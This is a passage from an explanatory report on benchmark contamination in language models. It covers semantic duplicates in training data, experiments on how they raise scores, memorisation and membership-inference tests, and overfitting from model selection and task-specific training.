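Spiesberger and colleagues call their prevalence figures lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and their judge missed some real duplicates. In a sample they labelled by hand, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces cases in which the training problem included the test problem. But false alarms can inflate the share of items with at least one duplicate, because each item is compared with at least 100 candidates. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of pairs, about 63% of items would have a false duplicate among 100 candidates. The second model's check reduces this risk. False alarms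 are also a hard way to explain the MBPP result, because the judge counted about 40% of the closest matches as duplicates, but the CodeForces figure is less secure.

It is also unclear whether all of this is direct contamination. Many people have written functions to flatten lists without hearing of MBPP, and would have done so even if the benchmark had been private. By Angulo and colleagues' rule, such a duplicate is a distributional phenomenon rather than direct contamination, though it may help the model as much as a paraphrase would. Keeping a benchmark of common exercises secret therefore doesn't guarantee that the training data has nothing equivalent to its items.

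Neither kind of search helps much with the other two routes. A court judgment may not resemble the exam question based on it, and a news report about a recession may not resemble the question that asked for a forecast.

### What duplicates do to a score

To find out whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3, meaning they trained the finished model a little further on new examples. They split each of three benchmarks in half, trained the model on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items in both halves. They also tested it on a control benchmark from a related area. If training improves the score on the whole benchmark but not on the control, they call the result shallow generalisation.

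The first benchmark, MuSR, consists of reasoning problems written as long stories. Its designers generated the stories from logical outlines. Spiesberger and colleagues used the 250 murder mysteries. They could make duplicates by writing a new story from the same outline, or by changing parts of the outline that don't affect the solution. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the worked answers for the training examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using the most heavily altered duplicates for MuSR and the paraphrased ones for ZebraLogic.

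| Benchmark | Fine-tuned on | Duplicated half | Other half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Nothing | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | Nothing | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP | Nothing | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
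| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

Training on semantic duplicates of half the MuSR mysteries raised accuracy on the other half by 22 points, as much as training on exact copies did, so the model can't just have been recalling particular answers. Training on texts that were merely close to MuSR items in meaning made little difference. Accuracy on the control, a set of detective puzzles called TrueDetective, stayed flat.

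The unchanged score on the control test, TrueDetective, is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Olmo 3 was scoring about 28% on it, and guessing would get about 24%. A model that close to guessing could become somewhat better at solving mysteries without scoring higher on such a hard test. Some of the MuSR gain may also come from imitating Claude's worked answers, since Spiesberger and colleagues found that a better teacher produced larger gains.

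With MBPP, by contrast, semantic duplicates raised accuracy on HumanEval, the control, from 55.3% to 67.0%. HumanEval also asks for short Python functions, so the model probably learned something about writing them. If so, part of the higher MBPP score is deserved, at least as a measure of writing short Python functions. Exact copies added about 17 points on the half of MBPP that they duplicated, only 2 on the other half, and nothing on HumanEval, which is much closer to the popular picture of contamination.

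ZebraLogic is a reason not to generalise from either. Its semantic duplicates barely helped, and one heavily altered version lowered accuracy on both halves to about 28%. Olmo 3 had also already trained on about half of the benchmark, so many items in the "other half" weren't new to it.

To test a lower, more realistic concentration of test material than these experiments used, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated from MBPP that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given item. They then applied that rate to MuSR, replacing 500 of 10,000 general training examples with duplicates of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, three small models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the remaining mysteries than the same models trained without duplicates.

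The "realistic" rate is debatable. The search found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, so the rate comes from a benchmark of much more common exercises. At that rate, one training example in twenty was a murder mystery, which is a lot for a general training set. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The two Qwen models are better evidence, since both showed a clear effect by the fifth pass.

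### Estimating the clean score

Suppose a benchmark has 500 items and a search finds 100 of them in the training data. The model gets 95 of those 100 right and 240 of the other 400, or 60%. Its total is 335 out of 500, so the developer reports a score of 67%. An evaluator who drops the exposed items will report 60% instead, and may conclude that contamination added seven points.

The 60% is a fair score for the 400 items, but it may not be what the model would have scored on all 500 without contamination. Call its uncontaminated accuracy on the 100 exposed items $a$. The clean score is then

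$$0.2 \times a + 0.8 \times 60\%.$$

This equals 60% only if $a$ is also 60%. If the exposed items are easier, and the model would have got 80% of them right anyway, the clean score is 64% and contamination added only three points. If they are harder, and $a$ is 40%, the clean score is 56% and contamination added eleven points. If the model would have got 95% of them right without exposure, contamination added nothing and the original 67% was correct.

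Exposed items may differ from the rest. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have semantic duplicates, presumably because more people write about them. Dropping the exposed items would then leave a harder test and make the score too low.

A second model can help estimate $a$. If a comparable model that never saw the 100 items gets 70% of them right, against 50% of the others, the 100 items appear to be about 20 points easier. Without contamination, the first model should then have scored about 80% on them, for a clean score of 64%. Zhang and Stadie use the same reasoning to correct for legitimate recency in forecasts. The method assumes that the items are easier by the same amount for both models. In one of their comparisons, a poorly matched control made a model look contaminated when a well-matched control had shown no significant inflation.

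The effect of contamination also depends on how many copies of a test document are in the training data. Zhang and Stadie re-analysed the Hubble project, in which researchers trained two otherwise identical models from scratch and inserted benchmark documents into the data for only one of them. A single copy of a document raised accuracy on the matching items by about one percentage point, 16 copies by about 21, and 256 copies by about 40. A search that only sorts items into exposed and clean doesn't distinguish between these levels of exposure.

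All these corrections also assume that exposure to an item helps only with that item. But in the MuSR experiment, a model trained on semantic duplicates of half the items scored 87.5% on that half and 87.9% on the other. An evaluator comparing the halves would find no inflation, although the training had raised both scores by more than 20 points. For the same reason, even the 60% in the 500-item example may be too high.

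### When outsiders can't see the data

Outsiders can't run these searches on most leading models because the training data is secret. Some researchers search the public web instead, assuming that a company probably collected whatever is easy to find. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched for 513 MMLU questions this way. They flagged 13.8% of the questions because the top results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences.

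This shows only that a model could have trained on the questions. A page that is online today may have appeared after the training cutoff, or the developer may have filtered it out. A developer could also have bought or generated data containing test questions that no web search will find. The most alarming figure, 66.7% for philosophy, is six questions out of nine. Reddy M and Karmakar also estimate that contamination added about four points to accuracy, but they got this number by multiplying accuracy by the share of flagged questions and a fixed factor of 0.4, not by measuring how any model did on the flagged questions.

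Dates offer a better way to detect contamination. A model's real ability should change gradually across problems dated around its training cutoff, whereas its knowledge of leaked answers should stop there, so a sudden drop in the score at that date is suspicious. This method detected the leak that Zhang and Stadie had planted, and dated it correctly. They also tested it on LiveCodeBench, which dates its programming problems by when they appeared in contests. The scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each dropped by about nine points at the model's own cutoff and did not drop significantly at the other dates tested.

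They also applied it to forecasts by more recent models. One comparison found a clear drop for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff, although only 60 of the questions came before that date. A second comparison, with models from other companies, found no significant drop for GPT-5.5 or for three other models. This doesn't rule out contamination, because the method could only have detected fairly large effects. Even when there is a drop, it doesn't show which documents caused it, and the method doesn't work on a benchmark whose items have no dates.

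Other researchers test the model rather than search the corpus, for instance by seeing whether it can complete a test item from memory. This checks for memorisation, but a model can benefit from contamination without being able to recite any test items.

The remaining option is to ask the developer. Angulo and colleagues had two coders examine 38 documents, including developers' own reports on their models, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. About 5% fully described their precautions against direct contamination, and 21% mentioned the subject at all. None fully described precautions against derivative contamination. The coders often disagreed on how to classify the documents, so these figures are approximate, but the gap in reporting is too large for those disagreements to explain.

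Angulo and colleagues argue that the entry for direct contamination should often be "unknown" when a model is closed. They want evaluators to also report whether nobody outside the company could check, nobody tried, or somebody knows and won't tell. An outsider who finds a benchmark's questions and answers all over the web has good reason to doubt a score on it. But without the training data or a clear drop in scores at the training cutoff, she can't say that the model trained on them or how many points to take off.

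## Memorised: answers recalled from training

A model may train on a test item without storing anything specific about it, and even if it does store something, its score may not rise. Showing that a model memorised a benchmark therefore takes more evidence than showing that its training data contained the benchmark. Most of that evidence comes from the model's outputs, which outsiders can examine without seeing the training data. But outputs are easy to misread, because a capable model can also produce text it has never seen.

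### Exposure, memorisation and exploitation

A model is exposed to a text if the text was in its training data. It has memorised the text if it stored information specific to that text, and it exploits the text if that information raises its score. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) tested how often the three occur together.

They trained BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in hidden words, on Wikipedia mixed with copies of test items and their answers. Most of the experiments used items from SST-5, where the task is to grade the sentiment of film-review sentences on a five-point scale. They kept a second set of test items out of the training data. To measure memorisation, they hid the grade at the end of each item and compared how often the model filled it in correctly for seen and unseen items. To measure exploitation, they first trained the model on the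 grading task, as BERT's users normally would, and then compared its accuracy on the two sets.

With 200 copies of the test items in the training data, memorisation reached 60 percentage points and exploitation almost 40. But with 100 copies and much more Wikipedia text around them, memorisation was 15 points and exploitation less than one, so the model had stored some answers but made almost no use of them.

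By contrast, when the copies appeared only in the first third of training, exploitation rose as high as 17 points, exceeding the measured memorisation. The model must have stored something that the fill-in test didn't detect. Magar and Schwartz suggest calling this implicit memory, and they treat their measure of memorisation as a lower bound.

BERT is tiny by current standards, and Magar and Schwartz warn that some of their results may not carry over to larger models. They also cite evidence that models like BERT memorise about a tenth as much as models that predict the next word, as nearly all current language models do. Their measure of exploitation compares seen items with unseen ones, so it would miss the pattern Spiesberger and colleagues found with murder mysteries, where training on half of a benchmark raised scores equally on both halves.

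### Two definitions of memorisation

One way to define memorisation is by what the model would have done without the text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, write $A(S)$ for the model that results from training on a set of documents $S$, and $M(A(S), x)$ for how well that model predicts a document $x$. The counterfactual memorisation of $x$ is the difference between two averages:

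$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big].$$

The first average is over models trained with $x$ and the second is over models trained without it. To estimate both, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. For any given document, about 100 models were therefore trained with it and about 300 without it. They measured performance as the share of tokens (words and word fragments) that a model predicted correctly.

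An old news report in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning models trained on it got 65 percentage points more of its tokens right than models that weren't. An automatically written article about share options scored only 0.04. The collection contained near-copies of it for other companies, so a model could predict it well without having seen it. The hardest texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them couldn't predict them.

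Under this definition, when a test item appears on 50 websites, each copy has a low score even if the model can reproduce the item word for word, because leaving out one copy makes little difference to the model. To find out whether the model memorised the item, an evaluator has to compare it with a model trained on none of the copies.

She will rarely be able to, because training even one extra model of current size is very expensive. Most researchers therefore use a definition that needs only one model. They give it the opening of a training text, $p$, and see whether it produces the actual continuation, $s$. If it does, the text is extractable. The probability of producing a continuation of $\ell$ tokens is the product of the probabilities of each token in turn:

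$$P(s \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} P(s_t \mid p, s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1}).$$

Long continuations are much harder to reproduce exactly than short ones. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, it will reproduce a 10-token continuation about 35% of the time and a 50-token continuation about 0.5% of the time.

A problem with this definition is that $P(s \mid p)$ can be high for reasons other than memorisation. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example of a model that completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". The sentence may well be in the training data, but the model could have guessed "John Doe" because it is a common placeholder name. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) notes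 that a model can count from 1 to 1,000 without having trained on that exact sequence.

Tiwari and colleagues filter out such cases by dividing $P(s \mid p)$ by the average probability of $s$ after many unrelated openings. A low ratio means that the continuation is simply common. In the largest Llama and OPT models they examined, 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would have labelled as memorised failed this test. They checked the ratio against counterfactual memorisation on only 50 sequences, in a small model, where the correlation was 0.71. The percentages are therefore rough, but they suggest that the simple definition greatly overcounts memorisation.

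Ghosh and colleagues show that the definition of memorisation can reverse a result. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on strings from an artificial language and tracked three of them, one frequent, one less frequent and one rare. If a string counts as memorised once the model can reproduce it well enough to pass a fixed threshold, the model memorised the frequent string first and the rare one last. If the model must instead do better on the string than a model that has never seen it, the order is reversed. The frequent string had more in common with the rest of the language, so the model took longer to do better on it than the general rules alone would allow.

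### Comparing with texts the model has never seen

A chatbot asked to repeat a passage from its training data will do so almost perfectly, but it will also repeat passages it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) uses this deliberately trivial test to show that reproducing a training text isn't enough to prove that the model memorised it. An evaluator also has to know how often the same procedure succeeds on similar texts that the model can't have memorised.

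The same mistake can occur with procedures that researchers actually use. One searches for a prompt that makes the model produce a particular sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. Cooper and colleagues found shorter prompts both for a famous remark by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky and for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model finished training.

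Their remedy is a matched comparison. The evaluator collects control texts that were certainly not in the training data but resemble the suspected text in source, format and length. She runs the same procedure on all of them and gives each text a score, such as the probability that the model reproduces it. With $N$ controls $W_1, \ldots, W_N$ and a suspected text $s$, she calculates

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \text{score}(W_i) \ge \text{score}(s)\}}{N + 1}.$$

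Suppose she has 99 controls, and two of them score at least as high as the suspected text. Then $\hat{p} = (1+2)/(99+1) = 0.03$. If the model had never seen the suspected text, the text's score would be like one more draw from the same pool as the controls, equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it would be in the top three only 3% of the time.

The evaluator can claim that the model memorised the text if she decided in advance to accept a false-positive rate of 5%, but not if she chose 1%. With 99 controls, her result couldn't have been below 1%, however high the suspected text scored, so a stricter standard needs more controls. The 3% is not the probability that the model did not memorise the text, which also depends on how likely memorisation was to begin with. The error rate applies to each text separately, so an evaluator who tests all 500 items of a benchmark at the 5% level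 should expect to flag up to about 25 of them even if the model saw none.

Cooper and colleagues applied this reasoning to OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before the end of the training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after it. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and tested whether it produced the next 10 exactly. It did so for 7.54% of the passages from its training data and 1.84% of the passages it had never seen, which gives an estimate of the false-positive rate. About 24% of the apparent extractions (1.84 divided by 7.54) were therefore false positives that a researcher without controls would have reported as memorisation, although the comparison can't show which ones.

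The true share could be higher. Entries from 2024 may be harder to predict because they cover newer events, which would make the baseline too low. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on how closely the controls match the suspected texts.

With 50-token continuations, the model reproduced only 0.74% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate was 0.04%, so each match was much better evidence of memorisation than a shorter match would be. Memorisation is harder to detect in benchmark items because the answer is often a single number or letter, which the model might have memorised, worked out or guessed.

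A model that fails the test may still have memorised the text, in a form that this particular prompt doesn't bring out. Another experiment by Cooper and colleagues suggests how much an evaluator could miss. They calculated the probability that Llama 3.1 70B would continue each passage of *The Da Vinci Code* correctly, and compared the results with those for a book that the same author published after the model was trained. By that standard the model had memorised 68.5% of the text, although a comparison of one book with another has no known error rate. Only 12.3% of the text would be likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, some of the remaining passages would take longer than the age of the universe to appear.

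Cooper and colleagues therefore want to reserve "extractable memorisation" for texts that beat the matched baseline and that someone could get out of the model with a realistic number of attempts. For benchmark scores, texts that meet only the first condition also matter, because Magar and Schwartz's experiment gives some reason to think a model can benefit from information it can't readily reproduce.

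### Completing and recognising test items

Several contamination tests try to extract benchmark items from the model. In the most direct one, researchers give the model the benchmark's name and the first part of an item, and see whether it can supply the rest. They often repeat the test without the name, because a model that does much better with it has probably seen the item presented as part of that benchmark. According to Fu and colleagues, word-for-word recall generally requires repeated exposure, and is more common with larger models and longer prompts. An exact completion of a long, distinctive item is therefore good evidence of memorisation, but a failure is only weak evidence against it.

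Another test hides a detail of the question and asks the model to restore it. In a multiple-choice question, the evaluator can hide a wrong option, because a good model could work out the right answer, whereas the question's writer was free to choose the wrong ones. But some wrong options are easy to predict. The answer to the sprint problem from GSM8K is 540, and an obvious wrong option would be 180, which a student gets by forgetting that the man runs three times a week. A model may fill in "180" just from general patterns in how people write tests, but one that fills in "517" was probably trained on the question.

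An evaluator can also show the model an item alongside several reworded versions and ask which is the original. Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024), in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, note that the reworded versions often sound less natural. A model could therefore pick the original because it reads better. The model will also sometimes guess correctly, so the test can at most support a conclusion about a whole benchmark, not a single item.

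All of these tests have the weakness that Cooper and colleagues identified. Without fresh items of the same kind, the evaluator doesn't know how well a model with no exposure would do. Fresh items are expensive to write, and an evaluator who has them can simply compare the model's scores on the old and new ones, which is how researchers test for overfitting.

### The published order

If the items in a benchmark file are in an arbitrary order, there is no reason to expect a model that has never seen the file to assign that order a higher probability than any other. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test that compares the original order with shuffled versions. The shuffled versions are nearly perfect controls because they contain exactly the same items.

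They divide the benchmark into blocks of consecutive items. For each block $i$, they calculate how much more probable the model finds the published order than the average shuffled one:

$$s_i = \log P(\text{published order}) - \text{average of } \log P(\text{shuffled order}).$$

For a model that was not trained on the file, these differences should average zero. If the average is clearly positive, the model was probably trained on the file. The evaluator can set the false-positive rate in advance. The test requires the model's probabilities but not its training data.

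To measure the test's sensitivity, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, each included between 1 and 100 times. The test missed all three sets that appeared once and detected all seven that appeared at least ten times, with $p$-values below one in ten billion. In further experiments, it detected some sets that appeared twice and became reliable at about four copies. The single copies it misses probably matter little, since Zhang and Stadie found that one copy of a document raised accuracy by only about one point.

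Oren and colleagues then tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B and other open models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The clearest exception was Mistral on a set of school science questions, with a $p$-value of 0.001. They advise caution about this result because one $p$-value that low is not very surprising among so many tests.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of multilingual benchmarks, applied the same test to models of about 7 billion parameters and reached a very different conclusion, reporting contamination in every model except one. The discrepancy may be real, since the benchmarks were different. But the test is valid only if the published order is arbitrary, and it isn't always. If a file lists several questions about one passage in a row, any competent model will assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues suspected a natural order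 in at least 14 of the files that make up MMLU. They also checked for false alarms by running their test on a model trained only on biomedical papers, which couldn't have seen the benchmarks. Without such a check, a positive result could reflect how someone sorted the file rather than contamination.

The test also misses paraphrases and items scattered across the web in a different order, because it detects only the benchmark file itself. A positive result shows that the model has memorised the order of the items, but not whether it has memorised their answers or how many points those answers added to its score.

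### Membership inference

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Most methods use the probability the model assigns to the text, assuming that training on a text makes it more probable. One popular method, Min-K%, uses only the least probable tokens, since a text from the training data should contain fewer very improbable ones. Other methods compare the text's probability with the probability a different model assigns to it, or with that of a slightly altered version.

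Fu and colleagues review evidence that these methods do little better than guessing on the Pile, a large public training collection. Their own tests on training data gave similar results. One explanation they offer is that language models mostly learn the general patterns of their training data rather than individual documents.

Fu and colleagues describe a common flaw in the tests that made these methods look good when they were first proposed. Researchers first tested Min-K%, for example, by treating Wikipedia articles about events before a model's release as texts it had seen, and articles about later events as texts it hadn't. A method could succeed on this test by telling old events from new ones. Comparing a text with an altered version can mislead in a similar way. If the evaluator replaces a word with a rarer synonym, the altered text becomes less probable whether or not the model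 has seen the original.

A watermark avoids some of these problems. A benchmark's designers can insert a random string into the file before publishing it, and later check whether a model assigns the string an unusually high probability, which general knowledge would not explain. This works only if the designers planned for it in advance and the string survived the developer's data processing.

### How well the tests agree

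Samuel and colleagues ran five tests on four models and eight benchmarks. If the tests all measured contamination, they should have flagged the same benchmarks. The table gives four of their results for Llama 3 70B. The next-item quiz shows the model a benchmark item and four candidates for the item that follows it. The last two columns give $p$-values, so low numbers suggest contamination.

| Benchmark | Picks the original wording | Picks the next item (25% by guessing) | Completes items better when told the source | Prefers the published order |
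|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 85% | 31% | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 70% | 25% | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 41% | 86% | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The wording quiz gives the strongest sign of memorisation for HumanEval and the weakest for IMDB. The next-item quiz and the completion test suggest the opposite, and the order test shows no sign of it in any of the three. A model could also do well on either quiz without having memorised the data, because reworded programming instructions may sound unnatural and neighbouring film reviews might be about the same film.

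Samuel and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on parts of six benchmarks, so they knew which material it had been trained on. The training data had worked reasoning in place of the original answers. None of the five tests reliably detected this training. Limited computing power may explain some of the failures, though many evaluators would face the same limits. The completion test used only ten items per benchmark and the order test used 100, whereas most of the benchmarks that Oren and colleagues tested had at least 500.

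The results are even worse for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and receives a reward when its final answer is correct. Ordinary training raises the probability of the exact text in the training data, and most detection methods look for that increase. Reinforcement learning rewards any solution that reaches the correct answer, so a model can train on a test question repeatedly without any particular text becoming unusually probable.

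In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two models on some of the problems from four mathematics and logic benchmarks, then tested whether detection methods could tell those problems from ones they had left out. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random trained-on problem above a random new one. Guessing gives 0.5. The averages for five existing methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.59.

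Their own method asks the model to solve a problem twice, the second time in a different way, and compares how the model's uncertainty rises and falls over the two solutions. If the patterns are very similar, the model may be stuck on one path that training rewarded. The method averaged 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on the other. That is a real improvement, but it still ranks a pair of problems the wrong way round about a third of the time, far too often to accuse a developer over a particular item. Two of the four benchmarks also had only 30 competition problems each, so those results could easily have come out differently.

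Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, compared ten detection methods and found that the accuracy of many fell towards chance on contaminated reasoning models. These models can also become more confident on similar items that weren't in their training data. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, conclude that detectors should examine how a model's internal layers respond to a problem rather than its outputs, and they report better results than with output-based methods. But their approach requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most leading systems. When an outsider tests such a system and finds no sign of memorisation, that is therefore very weak evidence that none occurred.

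### When recall is the ability being tested

Magar and Schwartz took their measure of memorisation from research on how many facts a model has learned. In that research, a model fills in the blank in a sentence like "The capital of Mongolia is ___", and a correct answer counts as knowledge. In their own experiment, filling in the grade after a film review counted as memorisation. The model does the same thing in both cases, but people want to draw different conclusions from it. Recalling the capital is the ability a geography quiz is meant to test, but recalling the grade doesn't show whether the model can judge a new review.

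Zhang and colleagues borrow a distinction from psychology between semantic memory, which is general knowledge such as grammar and facts, and episodic memory, which is of specific events. They would like models to have semantic memory without episodic memory, and counterfactual memorisation is meant to detect the episodic kind. This works for well-known facts, because a model can learn the capital of Mongolia from thousands of documents and would still learn it if any one of them were removed.

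Counterfactual memorisation is a less useful measure for obscure facts. Tiwari and colleagues mention that the word "Starlicide", the name of a bird poison, occurs only once in a collection of Wikipedia articles they used. A model trained on that collection could have learned about it only from that one article, so its knowledge would count as counterfactual memorisation. Yet a test of obscure facts is meant to reward such knowledge. The measure can show that an answer came from a particular text, but not whether learning it there was legitimate.

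Some memorisation seems unavoidable. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, models had always memorised some of their training strings by the time they were best at predicting new ones. So knowing some texts by heart doesn't show that a model has failed to learn anything more general. Ghosh and colleagues compare an English speaker and a German speaker who have both memorised a German paragraph. The German speaker relies less on rote memory because she could have predicted much of the paragraph.

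Recall replaces mathematical ability when a model retrieves the answer "540" without doing the arithmetic, but not when it remembers that a week's total is the daily distance times the number of days and then multiplies. Many benchmarks require a model both to remember knowledge and to apply it. A law exam, for example, tests whether candidates remember statutes and can apply them to a new case, so recalling a statute is part of the test, but recalling a memorised answer to the question is not.

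Even on a purely factual test, a model may have memorised the test question and its answer instead of the underlying fact. If it has memorised only that the answer to question 212 is C, it will fail when someone rewords the question.

A model may also have a misleading score even if it properly knows the tested facts. Suppose a quiz uses 200 facts to represent 10,000. A model would have known 60% of the 10,000, but its training data also contained many copies of the quiz, from which it learned 95% of the 200. It really knows those answers and could give them in any wording. But it knows only about 61% of the 10,000 facts, so the 95% score greatly overstates its general knowledge.

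## Overfitted: development fitted to the test

A benchmark score can be too high even if no test item ever entered the training data. Developers usually know which benchmarks people will use to judge their model, and they train and choose models with those benchmarks in mind. A model is overfitted to the test if some of the resulting gains don't carry over to new items that test the same construct.

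An evaluator who uses this label therefore has to show both that the developers aimed at the benchmark and that the model scores lower on new items. Neither is enough alone, because the new items may be harder, and a model developed with the benchmark in mind may also have become better at the subject.

Developers can overfit a model to a test without leaking test data into its training. They may compare many versions of a model on one test and keep the best, train on tasks that resemble the test, or try several versions on a leaderboard and publish only the highest score.

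### Choosing the best of many

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, all equally good. Each would get 80% right if it could attempt every possible item of a certain kind, but the benchmark has only 400. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{400}} = 0.02,$$

so the ten scores will scatter around 80%, typically by about 2 points. If the versions make their errors independently, the highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The developer should expect her best version to score about 83%. When she tries it on new items, she should expect 80%.

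The extra 3 points are luck, which she selected for by choosing the top score. With 100 versions, the expected excess would be 5 points. With ten versions and 10,000 items, it would be 0.6 points.

Versions of the same model also tend to fail on the same items. If their scores have a correlation of 0.9, most of the luck is common to all ten and doesn't affect which one scores highest. The expected excess falls by a factor of $\sqrt{1 - 0.9}$, to about 1 point. The excess is also smaller if the versions differ in quality, because the top scorer is then more likely to be the best version.

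### ImageNet and Kaggle

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows, on the same few test sets for almost ten years, and many suspected that much of the reported progress was overfitting. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building new versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. They drew new pictures from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and tested models from across the decade. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set.

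The fall looks like overfitting, but it could have other causes. As before, write $\hat{R}$ for a model's error on a test's own items and $R$ for its expected error on the unlimited supply that the items come from. The increase in error from the old test to the new one is then

$$\hat{R}_{\text{new}} - \hat{R}_{\text{old}} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{old}} - \hat{R}_{\text{old}})}_{\text{overfitting}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{old}})}_{\text{harder pictures}} + \underbrace{(\hat{R}_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}})}_{\text{chance}}.$$

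The overfitting term is large if reusing the old test has made a model score higher on it than on other pictures from the same source. Chance is the sampling error on the new test, at most about 1 percentage point in either direction for the 10,000 new ImageNet pictures.

Either overfitting or harder pictures could explain a drop in one model's score, but comparing many models can help tell them apart. If overfitting caused the fall, later models should have lost the most, because they came after more tuning on the old test. They lost less. AlexNet, an early model, fell from 56.5% on the old ImageNet test to 44.0% on the new one, while the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of models hardly changed.

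Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they built a test from only the easiest of the candidate pictures, the models' accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. Anyone who had seen only the 11-point fall would have mistaken it for overfitting.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied machine-learning competitions on the platform Kaggle. Kaggle normally splits each test set at random into a public part, on which contestants see their scores throughout the competition, and a private part, which decides the winner. Because the split is normally random, harder items can rarely explain a lower score on the private part. A contestant who has overfitted to the public part should do worse on the private one.

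They examined 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of submissions. In the 34 that used plain accuracy, public and private scores nearly always agreed closely. Even among the top submissions, any overfitting typically changed scores by less than 1 point. Most of the exceptions had identifiable faults. In one competition the split wasn't properly random, in another the public part had only 90 items, and in a third the roughly 4,000 recordings came from just seven people.

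Roelofs and colleagues cite several theoretical explanations, including that competing models resemble one another, which limits how much the best score can be due to luck. They also suggest that a test should have at least 10,000 items to avoid this kind of overfitting. Many language-model benchmarks are far smaller. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 items, and the murder-mystery part of MuSR has 250.

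These results are reassuring about reuse of a large test set, but they don't cover the choice of training data. Kaggle's organisers supply the training data for a competition, while a company building a language model can choose data that look like the test.

### Training on the task

A model that has practised thousands of multiple-choice questions has an advantage on a multiple-choice benchmark, even if none of those questions are on it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025). The term covers any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training, including choosing the training data mix by how much it raises benchmark scores. The researchers show that this can make comparisons between models misleading, though they don't consider it malpractice.

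The researchers tested 56 base models, which had not been separately trained to follow instructions, on MMLU and GSM8K. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, those from after November 2023 did much better than older ones. The researchers then trained every model further on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. After this training, the newer models' advantage almost disappeared.

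To check this explanation, they tried to recreate the advantage using only older models. They gave practice to one copy of each model and compared it with the other copy. Then they gave both copies further practice.

| Comparison | Lead on MMLU (points) | Lead on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer models over older ones, after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
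| Older models with practice over the same models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups, after further practice for both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Another experiment suggests that the practice mattered more than leaked items. Evaluators often score the benchmarks ARC and HellaSwag by checking which of four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no advantage when scored this way. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead listed the four answers and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models were clearly ahead on the same questions. Memorised answers would probably have helped in both formats.

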